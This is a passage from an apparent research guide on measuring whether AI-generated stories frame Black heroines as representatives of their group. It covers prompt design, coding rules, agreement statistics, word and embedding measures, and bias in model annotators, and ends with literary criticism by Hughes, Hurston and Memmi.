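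Names can also suggest the wrong nationality. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. They used surnames associated with Black Americans, but one model produced "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". A test that included a story about him would partly compare France with the United States.

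The type of cue affects the result. Lutz and colleagues found that Black personas mentioned resilience and strength less often when the prompt gave a surname than when it named the race. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of telling seven models who the user was, and more explicit cues led to larger differences between groups. A story test that used only names would therefore probably find a smaller gap than one that used racial terms.

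That smaller gap could mean that the model treats Black and white characters more alike, or that it didn't register the character's race. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess users' race from various cues. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time when it gave a name, depending on the list of names. Researchers should run a similar check on the names they plan to use before interpreting a small gap.

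Tonneau and colleagues also found that in 32.4% of cases, a single cue produced a racial difference in the opposite direction from most of the others. Their prompts asked for medical, salary and legal advice, and the cues described the user, so the figure may not apply to fictional characters. It is still a good reason to use both terms and names and to report the results for each separately.

Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one name. Weeber and colleagues chose five for each group from North Carolina voter records, accepting a name only if at least 90% of people with that name belonged to the group. But more names won't remove a difference in class if most names on one list suggest poverty and most on the other suggest wealth. Stating the character's job and income in the prompt would help. Another option is to state the character's race as well as a name, as Bonil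 and colleagues did when they gave Black and white heroines the same names.

### "White" and no race named

The test also needs stories about "a woman" whose race the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose role-model duty appears in 60% of stories about a Black woman, 15% of those about a white woman and 10% of those about a woman of unstated race. The 45-percentage-point difference between "Black" and "white" comes from which race the prompt names, and the 5-point difference between "white" and no race comes from naming a race at all. Comparing only "a Black woman" with "a woman" would give a 50-point difference that combines both effects.

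A model may give a character a race by default even when none is stated. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly all users were white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that it didn't know. For stories, a researcher could ask the model for the heroine's race after it has finished writing. *Who Should Be Generated?* includes a prompt that requires the story to state the protagonist's race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. This reveals the protagonist's identity but makes it so prominent that the story can't serve as the version with no race named.

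### Groups, genders and plots

A test with only Black and white characters can't show whether it is Black characters or white characters that a model treats differently from everyone else. Adding Asian, Latino and Native American characters would help separate these possibilities. Each group needs both women and men, because models also write the two differently. Six racial conditions (five groups and no race named), two genders, 20 plots and ten stories for each combination would come to 2,400 stories per model.

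The plots should vary in how much they invite community themes. A bakery has neighbours and customers, and a story about a street festival will involve a community whoever organises it. A missed flight or a chess match makes such themes less likely. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 situations, such as a job interview, with 79 characteristics. It collected one story per combination from each of 23 models in each of ten languages, about 650,000 stories in all. The study of older characters used 22 everyday topics and collected three stories per prompt from each model.

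Every story should come from a new session without a user account, since McKenna and Tshuma found that logging in changed the character's whole life story. Researchers should record the model's version, the date and the settings, and count refusals and faulty stories separately for each group. In the study of older characters, about 30 of Llama's stories contained long repetitive passages. Discarding such stories could distort the comparison if they were more common for one group.

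### A codebook of observable questions

Coders need written rules for labelling the stories. The question "Is this character framed collectively?" is too vague, because two careful readers could understand it differently. A codebook should break it into questions that a coder can answer by pointing to a sentence in the story.

A test for collective framing can start from *The representation of social actors* (van Leeuwen, 1996), which catalogues the ways English texts refer to people. Individualisation means referring to people as individuals, and assimilation means referring to them as groups. Assimilation can be aggregation, which treats people as numbers ("forty per cent of Australians"), or collectivisation, which uses a group term without a number ("this nation").

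Van Leeuwen illustrates the difference with two Australian newspaper reports on drowning from the same day. One gave the number of people who drown each year. The other was about Matthew Harding, a two-year-old who had climbed a fence and fallen into his family's pool. In a longer article about immigration, van Leeuwen found that the writer usually presented immigrants as quantities and the government as individuals, such as the prime minister, Bob Hawke.

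These categories don't transfer directly to short stories. Ruth, the baker from the first section, has a name and appears in the singular throughout, so van Leeuwen's grammatical signs would mark her as an individual. But the story also includes groups around her, such as the girls at the window and the women who never had a shop. The test should look at how the story connects her to them, and two of van Leeuwen's other categories help with this. One is the beneficiary, the person who gains from an action. The other is classification, which identifies people by what they are, such as their race or age, rather than by what they do, such as baking.

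Van Leeuwen also argues for starting from social meaning rather than grammar. In the sentence "People of Asian descent say they received a sudden cold-shoulder", the people are the grammatical subject of "received", but it is their neighbours and co-workers who act. *Van Leeuwen's Social Actors Network*, a more recent article, turns the categories into search patterns for large collections of text. These searches could find phrases like "girls like her", but a coder still has to decide what those girls expect of the heroine.

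A codebook for the present test could adapt three of the signs from the first section and add a question about the conflict:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who benefits from the main action? | The character; particular people; a town or profession; a racial or ethnic group |
| Whom does she inspire, or have to inspire? | Nobody; particular people; a group she belongs to, and which one |
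| Where do her strengths come from, according to the text? | Practice or temperament; a relative; ancestors or a people; no source given |
| Who resolves the central conflict? | The character; mainly someone else; both equally |

The second question measures role-model duty, and its wording could decide the result. If coders answered "yes" only when a heroine had to inspire others of her race, white heroines would almost automatically score close to zero, because stories seldom describe the people around them as white. Coders should therefore first record whether she has to set an example for any group she belongs to, such as women, neighbours or fellow bakers, and then record which group. The first answer would then also count the white heroine who saves her town, and the second would show whether the duty is racial.

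The fourth question is who resolves the main challenge. The study of older characters recorded whether it was the protagonist, another person or institution, or both equally. This separates characters like Ruth, who solve their own problems, from those like Jamal, the jobless father who depends on a social worker. The study also recorded whether helpers were younger or older than the protagonist. A test for race could record whether helpers belong to the protagonist's group.

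The same study had its coder, the model Claude Opus 5.5, quote up to three short passages as evidence for its estimate of a character's age. Requiring a quotation for every "yes" would make disagreements easier to settle. Human coders can develop the rules as the study's five authors did for a separate part of their analysis, by independently coding the stories on one topic, comparing their decisions and agreeing on a shared codebook. In this test, the stories used to develop the rules should be excluded from the final result, because the coders would have shaped the rules to fit them.

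### Hiding race from the coders

A coder who knows the heroine's race may find what they expect. Suppose that role-model duty appears in 30% of the stories about Black women and 30% of those about white women. In the stories about Black women, the coder notices 95% of the real cases but also labels 20% of the other stories "yes". In those about white women, the coder notices 80% of the real cases and labels 5% of the others "yes". The reported rates would be 42.5% and 27.5%, a 15-point gap caused entirely by the coder's errors.

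Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, measured this kind of error in models that label text. He gave 19 models short biographies that differed only in the person's name and asked yes-or-no questions about character and ability. On average, the models labeled a person self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often when the name was typical of Black Americans than when it was typical of white Americans. An error of that size could not explain a gap of 45 points. But he didn't ask about role models, and the experiment doesn't show how human coders would behave.

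The remedy is to mask racial words and names. A program or an assistant who isn't one of the coders can replace every protagonist's name with "P" and remove references to skin and hair. Replacing racial words with a label, as in "she spoke for all [GROUP] women", preserves the claim that she represents a particular racial group. Deleting the word "Black" from "she spoke for all Black women" would change the group to all women. However, the label will probably appear more often in stories about Black women, so coders may learn to associate it with them.

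Some stories will reveal race anyway. A plot about racism, a gospel choir or a grandmother in Lagos gives coders a strong clue, and removing it would mean rewriting the story. In the study of older characters, the coder didn't know which age the prompt had requested, but 74% of the stories about older adults stated the protagonist's age.

Cheng and colleagues showed that masked text can still reveal a lot about the group it describes. They removed names, pronouns and explicit references to race and gender from their generated personas, then trained a program to tell each group from all the rest. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. A program that always answered "not this group" would already be right 80% of the time for one race out of five, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Still, a reader could easily guess the group from words such as "almond-shaped"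 and "melanin".

Coders can record a guess about the heroine's race after they finish each story. If the guesses are no better than chance, the masking worked. If they are better, researchers shouldn't simply discard the stories that coders guessed correctly. Collective framing may have been the clue, in which case discarding those stories would remove the effect.

The researchers could check this more directly by taking 50 stories, changing the names and racial words to make a Black and a white version of each, and giving the two versions to different coders. Since the plots are identical, any consistent difference in the labels comes from the coders.

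### Do the coders agree?

Suppose that two people independently label the same 100 stories for role-model duty, with these results:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Coder A: no | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 85 stories, so their agreement is 0.85. Some of this would happen by luck, even if both ignored the stories and labelled them at random at the same overall rates. Both would then say "yes" 0.48 × 0.47 of the time and "no" 0.52 × 0.53 of the time, which adds up to 0.50. A statistic called Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining agreement the coders achieved:

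κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually treat 0.70 as acceptable, though at that level the coders still disagree on 15 stories, which a third coder or a discussion has to settle.

Kappa depends on how common the feature is. If both coders had found role-model duty in 5 stories and neither had found it in 80, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree on 85 stories. But chance agreement would rise to 0.78 and kappa would fall to about 0.31. The coders would disagree about 15 of the 20 stories in which either of them saw the duty. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table, and a separate one for each racial group.

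Coders can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they share the same expectations. Errors that are equally common for both groups make a real gap look smaller:

Observed gap = true gap × (share of real cases found + share of other stories correctly rejected − 1)

If both shares were 90%, a true gap of 56 points would appear as 45. Errors that depend on the character's race are more serious because they can create a gap where none exists, as in the masking example.

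### Comparing the two rates

Suppose one model writes 200 stories about Black women and 200 about white women, ten for each of the same 20 plots. After the coders settle their disagreements, 120 of the stories about Black women (60%) and 30 of those about white women (15%) show role-model duty, a gap of 45 percentage points.

Another 400 stories would give a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

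Standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.043

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.084, so the 95% interval runs from about 37 to 53 points. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Chance alone is therefore a very poor explanation for this result, and even a gap of 37 points would be large.

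### Stories that are not independent

This calculation assumes that each story is a separate piece of evidence, as if the researchers had drawn 200 stories at random from everything the model might write about each group. But stories from the same prompt share a plot and often many other details, so a tenth story about a baker may add little evidence to the first nine. In the study of older characters, for example, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

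Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, where m is the number of stories per plot and ρ is how strongly the labels of stories from one plot resemble one another, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical):

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten stories per plot and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 200 stories about Black women would give as much information about their rate as about 71 independent stories (200 ÷ 2.8). If the two groups had different plots and the same ρ, the interval for the gap would widen to about 31 to 59 points.

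Matching the plots recovers some of this precision. A festival plot may raise the rate for both Black and white women, and subtracting one rate from the other removes that shared increase. The remaining variation is in the gap itself, which might be 70 points for bakers and 20 for chess players.

The researchers can allow for this by calculating one gap per plot and treating the 20 gaps as the data. If the gaps average 45 points with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25 ÷ √20, or 5.6 points. With only 20 values, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.09, so the interval is about 33 to 57 points. The average gap in this example is still clearly different from zero, but an average of 10 points with the same spread would not be.

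Adding plots is therefore usually better than collecting more stories for each one. Two hundred stories about bakers could give a very precise measure of the gap for that prompt without showing what happens in any other plot. Names create the same problem. For their name-based prompts, Lutz and colleagues collected 100 answers per group, ten for each of ten names, so one unusual name could affect a tenth of that group's data.

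The study of older characters shows that grouping stories by prompt can change a conclusion. Protagonists resolved the main problem in 57% of the stories about younger adults and 46% of those about older adults, with 198 stories in each set. A test that treated every story as independent would give a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers instead grouped the three stories from each prompt when estimating uncertainty and found no significant difference.

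The combined figures also hid a difference between models. Llama's younger protagonists resolved the problem in 64% of stories and its older ones in 33%, while the rates were 58% for both groups in Gemini's stories and 48% and 47% in GPT-5's. A test for collective framing should report each model's gap separately, because an average across models might not describe any of them.

Several models with the same result also don't count as several independent confirmations. Le Jeune and colleagues looked for characteristics that models paired unusually often in their stories, such as being Jewish and working in finance, and asked people which pairings reinforced harmful stereotypes. A quarter of the harmful pairings appeared in at least half of the 23 models. The researchers suggest that this overlap comes from similar training data and methods. If five models share a source for the plot about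 the watching girls, testing all five shows how widely the plot has spread but gives less evidence about other models than testing five unrelated ones would.

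## What can automated measures detect, and what do they miss?

The test in the previous section would produce 2,400 stories for each model. At five minutes per story, two people coding every story would spend a total of 400 hours on each model. Software makes such comparisons practical. This table applies three kinds of automated measure to the invented story about Ruth, the baker whom the neighbourhood's girls are watching.

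| Measure | What it calculates | Result for Ruth's story |
|---|---|---|
| Word comparison | Which words are more common in stories about one group | One more use of "strength", none of "role model" |
| Similarity | How alike the stories about one group are | How closely it resembles other stories about Black women |
| A model as annotator | An answer to each coding question | A label for role-model duty, which may be wrong |

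Only the annotator assesses collective framing directly. The other two methods measure features that may accompany it, so researchers have to show separately that those features and collective framing occur together.

### Comparing words

The simplest measure counts how often each word occurs in stories about two groups, but the ratio of those counts is unreliable for rare words. If "great-grandmother" occurs four times in stories about Black women and never in stories about white women, the ratio is infinite, although four uses could easily be due to chance.

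The log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior solves this by adding some imaginary uses of every word to both sets of stories. (The Dirichlet distribution is a way to describe uncertainty about a set of proportions, such as the share of each word in a text.) For any one word, the difference between the two sets is:

δ = ln[(a + p) ÷ (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) ÷ (B + P − b − p)]

Here a and b are the word's counts in the first and second sets, and A and B are the total number of words in each set. The prior count p is the number of imaginary uses of this word, and P is the total for all words. Each square bracket contains the word's odds, its uses divided by the uses of all other words. Researchers usually base the prior counts on a background collection, so common words get more imaginary uses than rare ones.

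Suppose "community" occurs 300 times in 100,000 words about Black women and 80 times in 100,000 words about white women, with a prior count of 10 out of 10,000:

δ = ln(310 ÷ 109,690) − ln(90 ÷ 109,910) ≈ 1.24

The odds of "community" are therefore about 3.5 times as high in the stories about Black women. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ ÷ √(1 ÷ (a + p) + 1 ÷ (b + p)) = 1.24 ÷ √(1 ÷ 310 + 1 ÷ 90) ≈ 10.3

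Researchers usually treat a z above 1.96 as significant. With a prior count of 1, "great-grandmother" has a larger δ (1.61) than "community", but its z is only about 1.5.

The formula that gives a z of 10.3 treats all 380 uses of "community" as separate pieces of evidence, but a story about a community centre might use the word in every paragraph. If each story that contains the word uses it five times, the 300 uses come from 60 stories and the 80 uses from 16. The standard error should then be about √5 times as large, which reduces z to 4.6. With 20 uses per story, the comparison is between 15 stories and four, and z is 2.3. Counting the stories that contain the word, instead of its uses, avoids this problem.

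### From personas to stories

Monroe and colleagues published this statistic in 2008 under the name "Fightin' Words". Cheng and colleagues made it the core of *Marked Personas*, their method for comparing portrayals of marked and unmarked groups. They had two models each generate 90 personas for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, 2,700 in total. A word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it was significantly more common in their personas than in both those of white people and those of men.

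The method does not need a predefined list of stereotypes. When Cheng and colleagues tried such a list, GPT-3.5's white personas contained more of the "Black" stereotype words than its Black personas did. The list included "tall" and "athletic", which GPT-3.5 also used for white people.

The words "resilient" and "resilience" occurred mainly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. Cheng and colleagues connect this to the image of the strong Black woman, which other researchers have linked to psychological distress. But resilience can be a private trait. One Asian woman persona from GPT-3.5 calls resilience her strength and says she is "fiercely independent", which suggests individual framing. She then says she will strive to be "a role model for generations to come". The method's word list for Asian women includes "petite" and "almond-shaped" but nothing about role models, so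 a reader of the list would miss the duty she describes.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to 450 stories. For Black characters, the significant words were "black" and the names Tyler, Nathaniel and Ryder. A name recurs throughout a story, so a few stories about someone called Ryder can make "Ryder" significant. Of the words quoted in the first section, "determined" came from the stories about Latino characters and "dreams" from those about women. The Black characters may still have had duties to a community that the method missed, because there were only 90 stories about them and individual words are a poor guide to such duties.

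Three stories printed by Cheng and colleagues show what a word count can miss. Jack, a white man who "had worked hard all his life", dreams of seeing the world and comes home with a new appreciation of his community. Delilah Washington, a Black woman, faces prejudice at a media company and succeeds partly to prove her colleagues wrong. Li Hua, an engineer born in China, draws motivation from her Asian heritage. A count of "worked hard", "dream" and "community" would single out Jack, whose journey is the most private of the three. Delilah's story is about racism, but no one in it follows her example, and only Li Hua draws strength from a group.

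Later studies have controlled the comparison more tightly. *Marked Personas* let the models choose the scene, whereas *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used matched images of Black and white people. Models used words such as "troubled", "low-income" and "overcome" more often for the Black people. For a picture of a Black runner, one model invented a character called Zavier, from a poor neighbourhood "with limited opportunities". Since the images were matched, the scene is unlikely to explain the difference. However, these words describe hardship and don't show whether a character like Zavier overcomes it for himself or on behalf of a group.

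*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) focuses on the main character. A model extracts the terms that describe the character and the verbs for the character's actions, so a word about the street no longer counts as a personal trait. The instructions limit the model to terms that appear explicitly in the story. For Ruth, it might return "kneads" and "speaks", but it would have to leave out what the girls expect of her, because the story only implies it. Her story also contains none of the words "community", "resilience", "heritage" or "inspire", even though it was written as an example of collective framing.

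### Measuring how alike stories are

If a model gives every heroine from one group nearly the same plot, her story will resemble the others more than usual. Researchers measure this by turning each text into an embedding and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) ÷ (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) × √(y₁² + y₂² + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in one embedding, and y₁, y₂ and so on are those in the other. For example, the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The average similarity over all pairs of texts in a group measures how alike the texts are.

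In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) used this measure to study homogeneity bias, the tendency to produce more similar texts about one group than about another. In July 2023, they had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. The texts were in 13 formats, including stories, biographies and social media profiles. They collected 500 texts for each combination of race, gender and format, or 52,000 in total.

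Texts about each of the three minority groups were more alike than texts about white Americans. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was 0.04. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about white Americans about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

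Six other embedding methods gave the same result for race. Lee and colleagues also removed the words for race and gender and found differences of 0.34, 0.28 and 0.18. This check matters because the classifier in the 2,100-story study may have relied on the racial label itself.

The significance tests are less informative than they look because the scores are not independent. Lee and colleagues analysed nearly 13 million pairs of texts, but these came from 52,000 texts, each appearing in 499 pairs, so one unusual text affects 499 scores. Resampling whole texts would give a more realistic margin of error.

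The persona study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later found the same direction of difference in three newer models. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports a related pattern in pictures. In all three image generators it tested, images that a classifier labelled as Black were more alike than those of other racial groups. However, similarity between faces does not show what duties a character has.

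### Alike is not the same as collective

The invented plots below show why homogeneity bias and collective framing have to be measured separately.

| | Similar stories | Varied stories |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Every heroine opens a shop and inspires the local girls | A judge speaks for her people, a diver owes her courage to her ancestors, and a goalkeeper can't retire because children look up to her |
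| Individual | Every heroine leaves her office and paints by the sea | A judge takes up boxing, a diver avoids her sister, and a goalkeeper falls in love |

The columns of this table differ in how similar the stories are, and the rows differ in whether the characters are framed collectively. One group's stories can be less alike than another's and still be framed more collectively. Suppose that pairs of stories with the same plot have a similarity of 0.9 and pairs with different plots have a similarity of 0.5. If all the white heroines paint by the sea, their average is 0.9. If half of the Black heroines overcome poverty for their communities and the other half are queens who save their people, their average is about 0.7, even though only the Black heroines represent a group.

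Lee and colleagues print their most similar and least similar pairs of stories about African American men. The most similar stories both begin "In a world divided by prejudice" and end with the hero encouraging others to rise above it, so both give him the duty of a role model. In the least similar pair, one man feels "the weight of history on his shoulders" and the other wakes up in a world where skin colour no longer matters. The embeddings of these two stories are far apart, even though both stories are about race.

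Lee and colleagues also print 20 randomly chosen stories about white American men. Seven mention privilege, and in two of these the man is troubled by what his ancestors did. One seeks redemption for "the weight of his ancestors' actions". This is collective framing based on guilt rather than pride, in the racial group whose texts were the least alike. In the Brazilian studies, by contrast, white heroines mostly look for personal fulfilment. The very short texts and the phrase "White American" in the prompt may have made race more prominent in Lee and colleagues' stories.

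In a separate analysis that comes closer to measuring role-model duty, Lee and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together, to identify 15 topics. Two topics, which they describe as hardship and adversity, were the main topics of 42% of the texts about African Americans, 26% of those about Asian Americans, 19% of those about Hispanic Americans and 4% of those about white Americans.

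The five most typical words for each of these topics include forms of "resilience" and "inspire". One list also has "generation", and the other has "others". Many texts labeled "hardship" may therefore include a character who inspires other people. The racial gap in these topics is much larger than the one in similarity, but it doesn't measure the duty to be a role model, because nobody has reported how many of these texts give the character someone to inspire. Coders could find out by reading a few hundred of them.

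Shared hardship doesn't fully explain the similarity either. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-3.5 not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity, the differences from white Americans were 0.15 for African Americans, 0.16 for Asian Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. Differences also remained in stories about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one. That meal is for one person, so a group's stories can be unusually alike without giving anyone a duty to the group. If every Hispanic chef made the same dish, that alone would raise the similarity.

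Two answers to the same prompt can score as highly similar even when their ideas differ. An earlier study argued that language models in general write alike, and treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence could therefore come from answering the same prompt in a similar style.

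This criticism is less damaging to a comparison between racial groups. Lee and colleagues used the same formats for every group, so the effect of a shared prompt should largely cancel out. But they acknowledge that the remaining difference could be in sentence structure instead of plot.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and the label was a river for 80.5% of them. Researchers could label what each heroine wants in the same way. These labels would be easier to interpret than an average similarity, if they were accurate.

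### Using a model to label the stories

A model can apply the codebook from the previous section. The researcher gives it the story, the coding rules and one question, such as whether the heroine has to inspire anyone, with the permitted answers. The researcher also asks for a quotation that supports the model's answer. Unlike a word count, this method can use context. For Ruth's story, the model could connect the girls at the window with her belief that she can never close the bakery.

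In *Show, Don't Tell*, Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested how well models infer characters' intellect, appearance and power. They had GPT and Claude models write 2,000 stories that conveyed these qualities through actions, without words such as "clever" or "powerful". In one example, Sarah breaks through a supposedly impenetrable firewall within minutes. The correct label for her intellect is "high", while her appearance and power are labelled "neutral" because the story gives too little information about them.

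Google's Gemini then labelled the characters. It was most accurate when it read a whole story and chose the labels directly. Accuracy was lower when Gemini first listed adjectives for a character and GPT-4 chose the labels from that list, and lowest when Gemini compiled the list one sentence at a time. Lists of adjectives, like those in the study of Haitian and French characters, can therefore lose information from the story. The methods that used the whole story became less accurate as stories got longer, and most had only 5 to 30 sentences.

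In a second experiment, a model added demographic details to the original stories, which had none, making a character a woman, for instance, or African or Caucasian. Gemini's accuracy in labeling power fell by about 6% for women but not for men. It rose slightly for Caucasian characters and fell for the other racial groups. The most accurate methods also tended to have the largest differences between groups, so choosing an annotator only for its overall accuracy could make a racial comparison worse. Jaipersaud and colleagues did not test labels for collective framing, so it is unknown whether an annotator would find too much or too little of it in stories about Black characters.

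### How names and dialect change the labels

The previous section's finding about self-discipline comes from a much larger test of annotators. Törnberg collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 models between January and March 2026. His first experiment varied the names, using 39 questions, 200 names associated with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people, and 211 short self-introductions with remarks such as "Routine suits me fine".

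Names usually had small effects. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group, 116 (4%) showed a significant difference from white names after a correction for the number of tests. Black names raised the share of "yes" answers about being nurturing by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and Hispanic names raised the share about being poor by 2.2 points. The direction of the effect was often consistent across models even where individual results were not significant.

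The bias sometimes favored a minority group. All 19 models judged people with Arab names hireable more often, by an average of 7.6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid discrimination in hiring and overcorrected. Training could likewise make an AI annotator too willing or too reluctant to call a Black character a role model.

In the second experiment, the same content appeared in Standard American English and African American English. Dialect had much larger effects, shown here as averages across the 19 models.

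| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for African American English |
|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points |
| Educated speaker | −69 points |
| Hireable | −31 points |
| Intelligent | −18 points |
| Self-disciplined | −15 points |
| Angry | +15 points |
| Toxic | +9 points |

Törnberg points out that African American English follows its own consistent rules and that nothing in its grammar justifies the penalty on the top two judgements, even though they are partly about language. The results for hireability and intelligence are even harder to defend, because the speakers gave the same information about themselves.

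The introductions were not fiction, and none of the questions was about duties to a group. The results still matter for stories with dialogue, because if a heroine speaks African American English, her speech remains a racial cue after researchers have masked every name and racial term.

Collecting more stories won't correct an annotator's bias. Suppose that role-model duty appears in 30% of stories about Black women and 30% of stories about white women, but the annotator's bias adds 2 percentage points to the measured rate for Black women. In a test with 200 stories per group, that difference would be indistinguishable from random variation. With 20,000 stories per group, its z-score would be about 4.4, and the bias would look like a well-established difference between the two groups of stories.

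### Checking the annotator

The first safeguard is to mask names and racial terms, as for human coders. Rewriting dialogue in standard English would alter the stories, so it is better to keep the dialect and report results separately for stories that contain it. The annotating model should also come from a different model family than the one that wrote the stories. Jaipersaud and colleagues took this precaution because models tend to favour their own output.

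Next, researchers can repeat the previous section's swap test, with the annotator labelling the Black and white versions of each story in separate sessions. Suppose that, out of 500 stories, the annotator finds role-model duty only in the Black version of 40 and only in the white version of 10. The annotator has then created a gap of 6 percentage points ((40 − 10) ÷ 500), which is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 30 ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2).

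Swapping only names isn't enough, because Törnberg found much larger effects for dialect than for names. The swaps should cover each kind of cue that remains in the stories, including dialect where possible.

A model annotator's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether a character's race affected its answer. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) examined explanations from models used to judge texts with added cues about identity and status. For creative writing, only about 2% of explanations on average mentioned the cues, although some kinds of cue changed the verdicts considerably. A supporting quotation can show that an answer has some basis in the story, but not that the model would have given the same answer about a white character.

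Finally, human coders should label a random sample from each racial group without seeing the annotator's answers. The sample has to include stories the annotator labelled "no" so that the coders can find cases it missed. Törnberg warns that small samples are unlikely to reveal racial bias. If an annotator wrongly labels 10% of stories about white women and 16% of those about Black women, researchers need about 490 stories from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The swaps also help here because they compare each story with itself and need no human labels.

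The human labels can also correct the annotator's totals:

Corrected rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real cases that the annotator finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of other stories that it wrongly labels "yes". In the previous section's example, the annotator reported role-model duty in 42.5% of stories about Black women and 27.5% of those about white women. Correcting for the error rates in that example gives (0.425 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) for Black women and (0.275 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) for white women. Both equal 30%, so the gap disappears. Researchers have to estimate the error rates separately for each racial group, because a single pair of rates for all the stories would leave much of the false gap in place.

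## When does collective framing do harm?

A reliable count of how often models assign role-model duty would not show whether doing so harms anyone. A century ago, Black writers debated a similar question about human fiction when they disagreed over whether their work had to represent the race. They and later critics identified several ways flattering stories could do harm, but also gave reasons for wanting stories about heritage and solidarity.

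### Two audiences and a missing dentist

In *The Negro Artist and the Racial Mountain* (1926), the poet Langston Hughes wrote that Black artists worked under pressure from two audiences. Black readers asked them to "write about nice people, show how good we are", while white readers offered to pay for stereotypes that left their illusions intact. Hughes thought both groups would have told Jean Toomer not to write *Cane*, whose prose he ranked among the finest by any Black American. Most of the Black people who read it hated it, and white readers didn't buy it.

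Ruth, the invented baker whom the neighbourhood's girls are watching, would have suited both audiences because she is respectable and fits a white reader's picture of a strong Black woman. Hughes wanted a wider range of characters. He wrote of his generation, "We know we are beautiful. And ugly too." If a model makes every Black heroine admirable, its stories leave out the ugliness that Hughes also acknowledged.

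But Hughes didn't want Black writers to imitate white ones. His essay begins with a young poet who wants to be "a poet—not a Negro poet", which Hughes regrets. He was answering the Black journalist George Schuyler, who, according to The Nation's *May 22, 1967*, had argued that no specifically Black culture existed or should exist. Hughes described most of his own poems as racial in theme. A model that turned Ruth into a second Helen, the white baker who sells up and moves to the coast, would repeat the young poet's mistake. Hughes held that an artist "must be free to choose", and that includes the freedom to write about the great-grandmother's recipes as well as the move to the coast.

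The novelist Zora Neale Hurston was more concerned about characters who never reached print. In *What White Publishers Won't Print* (1950), she wrote that publishers avoided love stories about Black or Jewish people unless the plot involved racial tension, because they could then sell the book as "a study in Sociology". She thought editors were no more prejudiced than most people and printed what they expected to sell. The public, in her view, thought of minorities as museum figures "made of bent wires without insides". She argued that white readers accepted untypical characters of northern European descent but felt cheated by those from other groups.

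Hurston thought stories about exceptional Black people didn't solve this problem, because readers had already got used to the exception. She asked for realistic fiction about a Black dentist, undertaker or insurance official, since Black people were "at times just as boring as everybody else". She also complained that stories about educated Black characters kept ending in defeat. That complaint doesn't fit AI-generated stories well, since the Black heroines researchers have quoted from them usually win. But characters with ordinary jobs, dull weeks and complicated love lives are still rare among them.

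Hurston had a practical reason for wanting that dentist. She argued that as long as white readers couldn't imagine a Black person feeling what they felt, they would regard Black people as different, and would fear and dislike the difference. Her evidence was her experience of publishing and anecdotes such as one from a fellow novelist, whose neighbours objected that her Black characters think. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about readers that an essay can't test.

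### Traits that apply to everyone

Albert Memmi, who grew up in Tunisia under French rule, argued in *The Colonizer and the Colonized* (1957) that when colonisers called the people they ruled lazy, the accusation didn't come from observing them, because it didn't change with the facts. He was prepared to suspect laziness in individuals, even in many members of one group. But colonisers made the same accusation against farm labourers and against doctors and engineers who worked the same hours as their European colleagues. His argument gives a reason to suspect some generalisations before anyone has tested their effects. He called the habit of talking about colonised people only as an anonymous "they" the "mark of the plural".

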